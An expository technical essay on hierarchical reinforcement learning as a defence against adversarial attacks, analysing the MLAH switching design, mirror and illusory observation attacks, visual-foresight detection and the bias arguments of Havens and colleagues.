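# Switching between a nominal and an adversary-aware policy: hierarchical reinforcement learning as a defence

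## Attacks on a learned policy and the idea of a second policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network. Researchers have applied such agents to driverless vehicles, robot arms, power grids and air traffic management. In early 2017, two groups reported that deliberate changes to an agent's observations could make a trained policy act badly (Behzadan and Munir, 2018, *The Faults in Our π*s*). Research on attacks and defences has grown since then.

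One defence gives the agent several policies instead of one. A selector, usually a learned policy itself, decides which of these sub-policies acts. It chooses one sub-policy for normal, or nominal, conditions and another, specialised for attacks, when an adversary appears to be active. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) built an early system of this kind in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, and later designs have applied the idea to computer networks and drones. Neither sub-policy has to compromise between two sets of conditions, but the selector can switch late or wrongly, and switching may itself be hard to learn. Whether the arrangement beats a single robust policy depends largely on how a given design deals with those problems.

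### Rewards, values and advantages

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

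The agent aims to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. Nobody gives the agent this function, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from experience. The advantage of an action is the difference between the return expected after that action and the value of the state in which the agent took it. A common estimate needs only one step of experience:

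$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic's value estimate for the current state is 20. The agent's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 25. The advantage is 1 + 22.5 − 20 = 3.5, so the action turned out better than expected. If the same action had led to a state with an estimated value of 15, the advantage would have been 1 + 13.5 − 20 = −5.5.

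This estimate depends heavily on the critic. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) therefore sums the one-step estimates over successive time steps, multiplying each later one by a further factor of γλ. At λ = 0, only the first one-step estimate remains. At λ = 1, over a complete episode, the sum equals the discounted rewards received minus the critic's starting estimate. Lowering λ makes the result more sensitive to the critic's errors, while raising it adds more noise from the sampled rewards. The formula is still standard, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives it in the same form, warning that an approximate critic can bias the estimate. This bias matters for defence because some selectors use advantages to detect attacks. An advantage of −5.5 may indicate an adversary, but it may equally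 result from bad luck or a poor critic.

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a while, estimate the advantage of each action taken, and adjust the network's weights to make actions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. Reusing each batch of experience for several updates makes fuller use of the data, but doing so naively can change the policy far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits this change by clipping. PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and, at a typical setting of 0.2, removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an action with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further benefit. On seven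 simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39 (a single disastrous task pulled that average below zero). Clipping does not protect against a batch that an attacker has corrupted, because PPO still moves the policy, in small steps, towards whatever actions the data reward.

### Falsified observations, disturbed actions and live opponents

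According to Behzadan and Munir, an attacker can interfere with the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience or the actuators. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups attacks by whether they target states, actions, rewards or the model itself, and finds that most target the state or the agent's view of it. A white-box attacker has enough information about the agent, such as its network weights, to tailor an attack precisely, while a black-box attacker does not. Attackers also differ in what they know about the environment and in their budget, meaning how large or how frequent the interference may be.

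In an observation attack, the adversary falsifies what the agent observes but doesn't change the real state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the agent receives another state ν(s) from a permitted set, typically the near neighbours of s. The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment still transitions from s. A standard example is a car that receives a false position reading, plans a route from that position, and hits a wall.

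The assumed attacker varies widely in strength. Zhang and colleagues analyse the worst case, an adversary that picks the most damaging permitted perturbation for the particular policy it faces, and they test with white-box attacks. Havens and colleagues draw random perturbations from a fixed range, without fitting them to the policy. Success against random perturbations is weak evidence that a defence will withstand tailored ones. Keeping the network weights secret gives only limited protection, because a black-box attacker can train a replica of the agent and craft perturbations against that. Behzadan and Munir report that more than 70% of such perturbations carried over from one model to the other.

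Action attacks change the agent's action before it reaches the environment, so the agent may observe the true state and choose well but still have a different action carried out. Among the attacks that Wu and colleagues review, one lowers the immediate reward at each step, while another simulates future steps and uses its attack budget where a disturbance will do the most harm. Both need some model of how the agent and environment respond. A black-box alternative searches for damaging actions using value estimates from observed trajectories. Designers of defences often use a simpler adversary that either replaces the agent's action with some probability or adds noise to it.

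An opponent in the same environment doesn't need access to the agent's sensors or motors to attack the agent. It takes its own actions, and the next state depends on what both sides do. For example, the opponent could be an intruder in a computer network that the agent defends. Zhang and colleagues point out that both players see the true state in the textbook version of this game. Real opponents may see less, and they don't need to know the agent's weights, since they can learn from the way it plays.

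### What current defences offer

Wu and colleagues sort recent defences into five families. Adversarial training includes attacks in the agent's training experience, but it requires a lot of computation and generalises poorly to other attacks. Competitive training uses an opponent that also learns, and it has convergence problems in high-dimensional tasks. Robust learning prepares the agent for uncertainty directly, for instance by optimising against the worst case in a set of disturbances. Detection methods monitor for signs of an attack but are less effective against stealthy ones. A detector that compares the agent's actions with a learned reference is less sensitive to infrequent attacks and can raise many false alarms in short tasks. Distillation transfers a policy to another network to make it less sensitive to small input changes, but it is weaker against large ones. Most methods suit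 particular kinds of attack, and Wu and colleagues find no universal solution. A switching agent combines detection with specialised training, so it is exposed to the weaknesses of both.

### When one observation calls for two actions

Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their environments, naively mixing clean and attacked experience when training a single policy either destabilised training or added little robustness against strong attacks. They cite an earlier attempt on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to +21. Adversarial training there raised the score under attack from −21 to −5.

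Some attacks create a conflict that no amount of such training can remove. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019) describes one, the mirror attack. An agent has to reach the centre of a grid 21 cells wide, and the attack reflects its coordinates about the centre line. An agent in column 6, five cells to the left of the goal, then reads column 16 but should go right. An agent that really is in column 16 reads the same number when there is no attack, and it should go left.

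A policy that reads only the current observation has to respond to both cases with the same probabilities. Suppose that attacks cover a share p of the time steps, that the agent is equally often on either side of the goal, and that on reading 16 it moves left with probability q and right otherwise. Its average progress towards the goal, in cells per step, is

$$(1-p)(2q-1) - p(2q-1) = (1-2p)(2q-1)$$

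If attacks take up a third of the time, the best choice is q = 1, which means always choosing left. The agent then gains a third of a cell per step on average, but it walks away from the goal throughout every attack. If attacks take up half the time, the average gain is zero whatever the value of q.

Two sub-policies resolve the conflict because one can go left on reading 16 and the other right. If the selector picks the wrong sub-policy on a share e of the steps, average progress is 1 − 2e. When attacks occur less than half the time, the pair therefore beats the best single policy only if e is below the attack rate p, which is also the error rate of a selector that never switches.

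The mirror attack is an extreme case, and the argument weakens as attacks become milder. Lee and colleagues note that a false shift that leaves the agent on the same side of the goal does not change the correct move. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the loss the strongest adversary can inflict is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted false one. A single policy that responds smoothly to its input therefore loses little when the false readings stay close to the truth. Training for this smoothness even improved results without an attack in several of their environments. Mirrored coordinates, however, are far from the truth, and a policy that treated columns 6 and 16 alike would be useless for reaching the goal.

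Choosing actions at random can also limit the damage from an attack. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that the policy that is best without an attack earns no reward against an adversary that swaps the states, while one that acts at random still earns some. However, this randomness lowers performance when there is no attack. Under the strongest adversary, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state.

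Under the mirror attack, an agent that steps left sees its coordinate move right, so a policy that remembers its last action and reading could detect the attack from that alone. The case for a selector is therefore weaker when the policy is a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, than when it is memoryless. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that a recurrent network could also infer the hidden condition, but they prefer to give that task to a separate component.

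### The selector and three questions to ask of it

Havens and colleagues adapt an earlier hierarchy for agents with several tasks, treating operation under attack as one more task. At every time step, or at set intervals, the selector uses its switching signal to pick a sub-policy, which acts on the observation, whether or not it is false. The environment moves on from the true state and returns a true reward. Each sub-policy learns from the experience it produced, while the selector learns from the experience of all the sub-policies.

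Designs differ at almost every point in this loop. The most important differences are what the selector observes, when each part learns, and what happens when the selector chooses the wrong policy.

In the mirror example, the selector cannot rely on the current observation alone, because column 16 looks the same in both conditions. It needs other evidence, such as recent rewards, intrusion alerts or, in the system of Havens and colleagues, the advantages of the sub-policies. Their attacker cannot alter the reward, so the reward is reliable evidence, but it is slow because the signal changes only after a worse-than-expected outcome. An attacker who could also corrupt the reward could mislead the selector directly.

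The order of training depends on what the designer knows about the attack. The nominal sub-policy can learn alone in clean conditions. The adversary-aware sub-policy needs attacks to learn from, so a designer who cannot simulate them has to let it learn during operation. The selector's choices then determine which experience each sub-policy learns from, and early mistakes train the nominal sub-policy on attacked experience. Each part's learning problem also changes as the other parts learn, which is known as non-stationarity. Training both sub-policies beforehand avoids much of this, but the real attack may not resemble any used in training.

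Choosing the wrong sub-policy can be as bad as having no defence. In the grid, an agent walks away from the goal if it misses an attack or responds to a false alarm. An agent with only a nominal policy would never respond to a false alarm. To tell whether the switching or the sub-policies are at fault, experimenters can replace the learned selector with an oracle that receives the true condition at every step. If performance recovers, the learned selector was at fault. Havens and colleagues ran this test before trying their learned selector, because a hierarchy with so many parts can become unstable. They add that the oracle is not necessarily the best selector, since always matching the sub-policy to the condition may not maximise reward.

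## MLAH: a selector that reads advantages

Havens and colleagues presented the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH) at NeurIPS in 2018. They designed it for an agent that keeps learning while it operates and faces periods of falsified observations that nobody could simulate beforehand. Their main aim is to stop those periods from spoiling what the agent learns about normal conditions. They define an attack as any change to the observations that leaves the agent with a lower return than its learned optimal policy. This definition doesn't limit the size or form of the change, so the selector needs no model of the attack. It only needs evidence that results are worse than they should be, which the advantage provides.

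### The algorithm

MLAH consists of two sub-policies, each with its own value network, and a selector. All start with random weights. The designer may pretrain the nominal sub-policy alone in clean conditions, but usually cannot pretrain the adversary-aware one, because the attack is unknown.

The agent then operates in batches of T time steps. At every step, or at a set interval, the program computes two advantages from the agent's recent experience, one with each sub-policy's value network. The selector observes only these two numbers, which can come from the last step alone or from a generalised advantage estimate over the last h steps. It picks a sub-policy, which acts on the agent's observation, and the environment returns the true reward. Lee and colleagues point out in their later account that the selector and the acting sub-policy receive the same reward.

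At the end of the batch, the two sub-policies and the selector each learn through a separate PPO update. Each sub-policy learns from its own steps, while the selector learns from all the steps, with the pair of advantages as its input. Havens and colleagues concede that PPO may not be the best method for choosing between two options, but they kept it so that the design would extend to any number of sub-policies.

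One of their test tasks, InvertedPendulum, gives a concrete case. The agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. Take a discount of 0.99, and suppose that an attack begins with a false reading that shows the pole leaning badly. The nominal value network put the previous observation at 50 and puts the new one at 30. The other value network has learned from attacked experience, so its estimates were lower to begin with, and it goes from 32 to 30. The two advantages are

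$$\hat{A}_{nom} = 1 + 0.99 \times 30 - 50 = -19.3$$

$$\hat{A}_{adv} = 1 + 0.99 \times 30 - 32 = -1.3$$

Both calculations use the same reward and the same two observations. The step went much worse than expected for normal operation, but about as expected for operation under attack. The selector receives the pair (−19.3, −1.3) and should switch to the adversary-aware sub-policy.

Choosing the sub-policy with the higher advantage would be simpler, but that rule fails when there is no attack. If the two estimates hold steady at 50 and 32, the advantages are 0.5 and 0.68, and the rule picks the adversary-aware sub-policy. Low estimates rarely lead to large negative advantages, however good or bad the policy is. Also, only one sub-policy acts at a time, so the other's advantage comes from actions it did not choose. The selector therefore has to learn from reward which sub-policy to use for each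 pair of advantages.

Two versions of the paper differ in what the selector outputs. In the July 2018 preprint by Havens and colleagues, it picks a sub-policy directly. In the conference version's algorithm, it chooses between staying with the current sub-policy and switching, although the experiments section still gives its two options as nominal and adversarial. The difference matters because an advantage measures a change in expected return, so the signal can be brief. If the nominal estimate in the example settles at 30 after the drop, the next one-step advantage is 1 + 29.7 − 30 = 0.7, which looks normal. A brief signal is enough for a selector that switches once and then stays, but one that chooses afresh at every step needs the signal to last, which is a good reason to use a rolling window. However, a selector can only choose sensibly between staying and switching if its input includes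 which sub-policy is acting, and the two advantages don't contain that information.

### Why advantages and not raw observations

MLAH adapts an earlier hierarchy, Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies, whose selector observes the state of the environment. The best sub-policy for a given state depends on a hidden condition, so what that selector has learned goes out of date whenever the condition changes, and its designers reset it at intervals. MLAH's selector instead reads a pair of advantages, whose meaning is more stable. A large shortfall against the nominal estimate is a sign of trouble whatever state the agent is in and however the attacker caused it. Havens and colleagues argue that the mapping from advantages to sub-policies is the same across conditions, at least under some assumptions, and that this makes their approach preferable to a recurrent network that infers the condition from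 past observations. They acknowledge that the signal may be noisy, since an advantage depends on the particular path the agent took.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Havens and colleagues found the idea appealing because an attack should, by definition, lower the advantage, whatever method the attacker used. Another reviewer noted that this argument applies mostly when the agent already has good value estimates, which it lacks early in learning.

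### A loop that has to start somewhere

Good value estimates depend on good choices by the selector. If it sends attacked steps to the nominal sub-policy, the nominal value network trains on a mix of normal and attacked steps, and its advantages become less informative to the selector. When the selector chooses well, each value network trains on less mixed experience, so the two advantages separate more clearly and the next choices are easier.

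Havens and colleagues compare this process to expectation maximisation, a statistical method for data that come from several hidden sources. The method assigns each data point to its likely source, refits a model of each source to the points assigned to it, and repeats. In MLAH the selector makes the assignments, and the sub-policies are the models being refitted. To illustrate this, Havens and colleagues simulated noisy value estimates for a game on a plane with two possible goals, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), only one of which is active at a time. At first the advantages are almost all noise. As each estimate improves a little, the selector chooses a little better, which improves the estimates again. A single reward signal drives the process, and nobody has to label any step as clean or attacked.

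Ordinary expectation maximisation never makes the fit to the data worse from one round to the next, but Havens and colleagues offer no such guarantee for MLAH. They write only that the process can "hopefully" produce an accurate selector and good sub-policies together, and they call a stable learning sequence challenging to achieve. They report that the loop can start from two random sub-policies if the attack changes the rewards strongly enough. Pre-training the nominal sub-policy makes the start easier, because one of the two value networks is then informative from the first attack onwards. It also fixes which sub-policy is the nominal one, since two random sub-policies are interchangeable.

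### Random attacks and an oracle selector

In most of the experiments, the attacker added random numbers to the observation. A range centred on zero gives white noise, while an off-centre range gives a bias attack, which pushes the readings in one direction on average. In the standard schedule, the attacker perturbed every step for 5,000 steps, left the agent alone for 10,000, then repeated the cycle. The supplement to the conference version adds one example of a gradient-based attack, which the attacker tailors to the agent's policy. One reviewer of Havens and colleagues' paper thought uniform noise was a crude test for a method presented as working against any attack.

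Havens and colleagues compared MLAH with plain PPO, which trains a single policy on both clean and attacked steps. Their main table uses an oracle selector, so the figures show what two sub-policies can achieve with perfect switching, not whether the learned selector can detect attacks.

The table describes the timing of attacks with two probabilities. A clean step is followed by another clean step with probability m, and an attacked step is followed by a clean one with probability n. An attack lasts 1/n steps on average, and the share of attacked steps is (1 − m)/(1 − m + n). This share is one half in every row with attacks. These rows differ only in how long the attacked and clean spells last, so a higher row means slower alternation, not more attacked steps.

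| m / n | Average attack, in steps | Evaluation return, plain PPO | Evaluation return, oracle MLAH | Training return, plain PPO | Training return, oracle MLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / – | no attacks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.995 / 0.005 | 200 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

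The returns are normalised averages over 40 rounds of policy updates, rounded to two decimals. Training returns include the attacks and some random exploration, while evaluation returns include neither.

The most striking contrast, 0.99 against 0.471, therefore compares performance in clean conditions. It shows how much a single policy's normal performance suffers when half its training experience is false, but provides little evidence about coping with an attack. The 0.99 is also close to what the design guarantees, because the oracle sends every attacked step to the other sub-policy, so the nominal one is trained only on clean experience and then tested in clean conditions. A learned selector would let some attacked steps through to the nominal sub-policy.

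The training returns come closer to measuring performance under attack, but show smaller gains. With attacks of 200 steps, the oracle version earned 0.553 against 0.238, though with a standard deviation of 0.242. At 20 steps the difference is well within one standard deviation, and at two steps it almost disappears. Havens and colleagues suggest that when the conditions alternate quickly, a single policy can learn the mixture as if it were one condition. Their calculation of how much experience under attack biases the value estimates gives a similar pattern. A reviewer noted that the submitted version omitted the number of random seeds and the size of the perturbations, which makes the standard deviations hard to interpret.

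On InvertedPendulum, with the 5,000 and 10,000 schedule, the learning curves show the same pattern. Under a bias attack across the whole range of states, plain PPO never learned a workable policy, while oracle MLAH improved almost continuously. Plain PPO still struggled when the bias was weaker. On MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, Havens and colleagues used strong white noise. Plain PPO averaged about 30 points, between a maximum of about 95 without the attack and a minimum of about 5 under it.

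On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the single PPO policy did better than oracle MLAH under a white-noise attack, although MLAH did far better in clean conditions. Wrong switching cannot be the cause, because the oracle always chose the correct sub-policy. The adversary-aware sub-policy was worse at hopping on noisy readings than the single policy, which had learned from both clean and noisy readings.

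Havens and colleagues call this a curious observation and leave it unexplained. One plausible cause is that the two sub-policies split the training data. On the standard schedule, the adversary-aware sub-policy has to learn to hop from only a third of the steps, all of them noisy. The single policy can learn to hop on clean readings and transfer most of the skill to noisy ones, because white noise, unlike mirrored coordinates, seldom makes the opposite action correct. Since each sub-policy gets less data, using two is worthwhile only when the two conditions require different behaviour.

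All these comparisons are against plain PPO. They show that separate sub-policies can beat an unprotected policy, which is easier than beating one trained for robustness. Zhang and colleagues later remarked that the MLAH paper does not discuss how to train a single agent robustly.

### The learned selector

The main evidence that a selector can switch sub-policies appropriately without being told whether an attack is under way comes from one run on InvertedPendulum. The two sub-policies started out random, the bias attacks followed the usual schedule, and the agent had no information about which observations were false. Havens and colleagues' plot of the selector's choices shows that, after an initial period of learning, it used one sub-policy during the attacks and the other between them, with few exceptions.

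This shows that the advantages carried enough information for detection, but not how much reward the agent lost to the remaining errors or to the initial confusion. To see that loss, a reviewer of Havens and colleagues' paper asked for learning curves for the learned selector on the same axes as the oracle's. The reviewer also asked what the adversary-aware sub-policy had learned. It might correct for the bias in the readings, or ignore them and play a fixed routine.

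The conference version partly answers this by testing the mirror attack on an 11-by-11 grid world. The nominal sub-policy first trained for about 40,000 actions without attacks. Attacks then came at intervals of 5,000 actions. Within about 50,000 further actions, MLAH had learned to switch sub-policies and, starting from a random policy, to counter the mirroring. Because the right move under this attack is the reverse of the one the reading indicates, a routine that ignored the readings could not have solved the task.

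Rewards varied widely while the two skills developed together. Havens and colleagues attribute this to the loop in which a noisy value function leads to poor switching, which in turn makes the value function noisy. They say harder tasks may need a more stable algorithm. Lee and colleagues examined that instability in a larger grid the following year.

### Can an attacker leave the advantage undisturbed?

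Havens and colleagues argue that even an attacker who could produce a series of plausible false states would disturb the advantage, which they use as the switching signal. To avoid this, the attacker would have to keep showing the agent states in which the agent would expect rewards as bad as those it is actually getting. They consider such perturbations especially hard or even infeasible to compute. Behzadan and Munir, in their survey of the field, attribute this claim to them without endorsing it. Havens and colleagues' experiments do not test the claim, because they use random noise, which is not designed to avoid detection.

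The arithmetic of the advantage supports part of the claim. Write o for what the agent observes, true or false. If the one-step advantages over T steps are added up with the usual discounting, the intermediate value estimates cancel:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k \hat{A}_k = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^T V(o_T) - V(o_0)$$

The attacker cannot change the rewards, and the term with V(o_T) shrinks as T grows. If the first observation was accurate and its value estimate correct, any loss of return must eventually appear in the advantages.

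The attacker has some control over when it appears. Suppose the value estimate is 50, the discount is 0.99, and the attack cuts the reward from 1 to 0. The advantage stays at exactly zero if the next false observation has an estimated value of 50/0.99, or about 50.5, and the one after that about 51. With rewards of at most 1 per step, no state can be worth more than 100, and the series reaches that ceiling after 69 steps. Until then the agent earns nothing and the nominal advantage looks normal. To find such a series, an attacker would need access to the value network and enough freedom over the observations. An attacker who doesn't keep the advantage at exactly zero could spread the loss over many steps so that each advantage stays within the usual noise. An attacker who falsifies the very first observation is also not bound by the condition on V(o_0).

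*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) presents attacks of roughly this kind. It trains an attacker to reduce the agent's return while keeping the agent's observations statistically close to normal. In the perfect version, the attacker falsifies the first observation, then generates each later one by applying the environment's ordinary dynamics to the false state and the agent's real actions. An agent with a memory can detect the plain mirror attack because the coordinate it observes moves in the opposite direction to its steps. Under an illusory attack, the observed coordinate would move in the same direction as its steps, so the agent would see itself approaching the goal while it walked away from it.

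Such consistency makes the attack less damaging. In a one-step example with a normal return of 1, an unrestricted attack drives the return to 0, whereas the perfect illusory attack reduces it only to 1/6. On four standard control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the victim a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught almost all conventional attacks but very few illusory ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test MLAH, which depends on a trustworthy reward signal during operation. They assume that the agent under attack has no such signal. If the agent in the grid receives a true reward for each step towards the goal, the reward for its first wrong step contradicts the illusion. If the only reward is a prize at the goal, the agent's observations and value estimates agree until it believes it has arrived and no prize comes. The claim of Havens and colleagues therefore holds best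 where rewards are frequent, true and available during operation. A deployed robot or network controller may have no such signal, since designers often compute rewards in simulation from information that is missing in the field.

Detection comes late even when the reward is accurate and the attacker is careless. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must receive an unexpected reward before it can detect an attack, and that it may need to undergo long attacks before it learns to interpret the advantages. One reviewer thought this limitation deserved more than a sentence, because in tasks with long horizons and sparse rewards, the consequences of a bad action may not appear until much later.

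The share of steps on which a delayed selector is wrong depends on how long the attacks last. On the 5,000 and 10,000 schedule, a selector that takes 100 steps to react to each change is wrong on 200 steps out of 15,000, or 1.3%. If clean and attacked spells last five steps each, a two-step delay makes it wrong 40% of the time. The slow schedule in the experiments thus favours the learned selector as well as the separate sub-policies.

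### Visual foresight, a detector that needs no reward

An earlier defence avoids the delay by checking each observation before the agent acts on it. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current video frame from the preceding frames and the agent's actions. The agent's policy then computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the observed one. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the program flags an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame. The defence is meant to repair the observation, so the agent keeps using its original policy and has no second one.

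Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games, with a million training frames per game and three established attacks that use the policy's own weights to craft perturbations. These attacks were much more targeted than the random noise in the MLAH experiments. With half of all frames under attack, the detector compared favourably with three detectors built for single images, and Behzadan and Munir summarise its detection rate as 60% to 100%. The action distance also remained informative during attacks on 200 consecutive frames. Acting on predicted frames preserved much of the agents' score even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps. But the results depended on accurate prediction, and Lin and colleagues expect difficulty outside controlled settings, where the next frame is harder to predict.

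Havens and colleagues class visual foresight as unable to adapt to a change in the attacker's strategy. They overstate their source when they write that Lin and colleagues reported that a series of likely false states can fool it. Lin and colleagues tested only attackers who were unaware of the defence, and they discuss a better-informed attacker as an open problem. Such an attacker might start early enough to corrupt the frames that feed the predictor, or craft perturbations that make the predictor produce a misleading frame. They thought starting early would make the attacker easier to spot, and they knew of no predictor that could be made to produce a misleading frame in this way.

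Visual foresight detects the start of a mirroring attack immediately but can then lose track of it. Suppose the predictor looks back one step on the 21-cell grid, where the goal is in column 11. The agent moves right from column 5 to column 6 just as the mirroring begins, so it reads 16 while the predictor gives 6. The policy would go left on 16 and right on 6, which raises the alarm, and the agent correctly goes right. It now reads 15, but the predictor starts from the false 16, adds the move to the right, and gives 17. The policy goes left on both numbers, so there is no alarm and the agent turns away from the goal. MLAH misses the start of the attack, but it keeps receiving evidence for as long as the wrong moves reduce the reward, and it can learn a sub-policy that reverses them.

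*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) later rebuilt the detector for Pong and Freeway and found gaps against much more ordinary attacks. In Pong, small perturbations lowered an undefended agent's score from +21 to about −21. Visual foresight restored the score to +21 when the attacker computed a new perturbation for each state. Against four attacks that reuse a perturbation across states, it scored about 0 in two cases and about −20 in the other two. A single policy trained with the smoothness method of Zhang and colleagues kept +21 against all five attacks. When the perturbations doubled in size, that policy's scores fell to between about −15 and −21, while visual foresight still scored +21 against the first attack and stayed positive against two others. In Freeway, where the undefended agent scores 34 without an attack, the smooth policy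 was more consistent at the doubled size, scoring between 29 and 30 under all five attacks, while visual foresight ranged from 1 to 33.

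## Why two policies should be less biased than one

Havens and colleagues also argue mathematically for separate sub-policies. They claim that an agent with a separate nominal sub-policy estimates the value of normal operation more accurately than an agent with only one policy, and that this accuracy raises the return that a policy update can guarantee. The first claim holds under a simple condition on the timing of attacks, although they describe that condition incorrectly. Their proof of the second claim contains errors.

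### Attacks as a two-state Markov chain

The model describes only when attacks happen, not how they falsify observations. As in the oracle experiments, the next step is nominal with probability m after a nominal step and with probability n after an attacked one. Steps before the current one do not affect these probabilities.

Over a long run, attacks must begin as often as they end. Write p₀ for the share of nominal steps and p₁ for the share of attacked ones. Attacks begin at a rate of p₀(1 − m) per step and end at a rate of p₁n. Setting the two rates equal, with p₀ + p₁ = 1, gives

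$$p_1=\frac{1-m}{n+(1-m)},\qquad p_0=\frac{n}{n+(1-m)}$$

If m is 0.9 and n is 0.3, for example, three quarters of all steps are nominal.

### The two biases

Let V₀ be the expected return of an agent that always operates under nominal conditions, and V₁ the expected return under permanent attack. V₁ is lower than V₀ because Havens and colleagues count only harmful changes as attacks.

A single policy has one value network for both conditions. The analysis takes its estimate to be the average of V₀ and V₁, weighted by the long-run shares p₀ and p₁. For the nominal sub-policy, the weights are instead the probabilities for the step after a nominal one, which gives mV₀ + (1 − m)V₁. The bias is the amount by which each estimate falls short of V₀:

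$$\delta_{single}=\frac{(1-m)(V_0-V_1)}{1-m+n},\qquad \delta_{nom}=(1-m)(V_0-V_1)$$

The table gives both biases as a percentage of the gap between V₀ and V₁. The first four rows use the settings from the oracle experiments. For the single policy, the bias always equals the share of attacked steps.

| m | n | Bias of the single policy | Bias of the nominal sub-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 50% | 0.5% |
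| 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 31% | 40% |

If V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 0, the single policy in the first row gives normal operation a value of 50, and the nominal sub-policy gives it 99.5. When m and n are both 0.5, the next step is equally likely to be attacked under either current condition, so separating the conditions does not reduce the bias. In general, δ_nom equals (1 − (m − n)) times δ_single, so separation removes a share m − n of the single policy's bias.

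### The condition is persistence

Havens and colleagues assume that n is smaller than m. This means that conditions tend to last, not that nominal states are more common than attacked ones, as they explain it. Communications engineers use the same chain, called the Gilbert–Elliott channel, to model a radio link that alternates between good and bad spells. Douik, Sorour and colleagues (2013), in *Delay Minimization for Instantly Decodable Network Coding in Persistent Channels*, define the memory of such a channel as 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities, which is m − n in the notation used here.

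Most steps are nominal when m + n exceeds 1, which is a different condition from n < m. With m = 0.6 and n = 0.1, only 20% of steps are nominal, but n is smaller than m and separation halves the bias. With m = 0.6 and n = 0.9, about 69% of steps are nominal, but attacks rarely last more than one step. An attack is then more likely just after a nominal step than at a random moment, so the nominal sub-policy is more biased than the single policy.

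The wrong description does not affect the proof, which uses only the inequality. Attacks took up exactly half the steps in every attacked row of the oracle experiments, so nominal steps were not in the majority there either. To judge whether the result applies, a designer needs to know how long attacks last rather than how rare they are.

### Looking further than one step

The formula for the nominal sub-policy looks only one step ahead, whereas a value estimate covers all future rewards. An attack that starts 50 steps from now lowers the return too. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, takes this into account. Suppose that every nominal step earns one fixed reward and every attacked step a lower one. The expected return from a nominal step then falls short of V₀ by

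$$\frac{\gamma(1-m)}{1-\gamma(m-n)}\,(V_0-V_1)$$

With m = 0.995, n = 0.005 and a discount of 0.99, the shortfall is 25% of the gap instead of 0.5%. A value network that learned accurately from the rewards following nominal steps would reach the lower estimate. With a discount of 0.9, distant attacks count for less, so the shortfall is 4%. The nominal estimate is always at least slightly closer to V₀ than the single policy's, because the current step is certain to be nominal. The size of the benefit therefore depends on persistence and is smaller than the paper's formula suggests.

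This shortfall may not even be a bias. An agent that will meet attacks should expect a lower return than V₀, so an estimate 25% below it could be correct. The formulas also use the same V₀ and V₁ for both agents, although these values depend on what each policy has learned. They therefore leave out the main purpose of an adversary-aware sub-policy, which is to raise the return under attack.

Havens and colleagues check the single-policy prediction against one experiment, on MountainCarContinuous. From returns of about 95 without the attack and 5 under it, they predict a bias of about 60 points and a return of about 30, close to what plain PPO earned. Since the gap between the two returns is 90, a bias of 60 requires attacks on two thirds of the steps. Their standard schedule has attacks on one third, for which the formula gives a bias of 30 and a return of 65. They do not state m and n for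 this run, so the match is weak support for the prediction.

### From value estimates to guaranteed improvement

The second half of the argument builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. An agent measures advantages in the states that its old policy visited, but an updated policy will visit somewhat different ones. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the harm this mismatch can do:

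$$R(\pi_{new})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{new})-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

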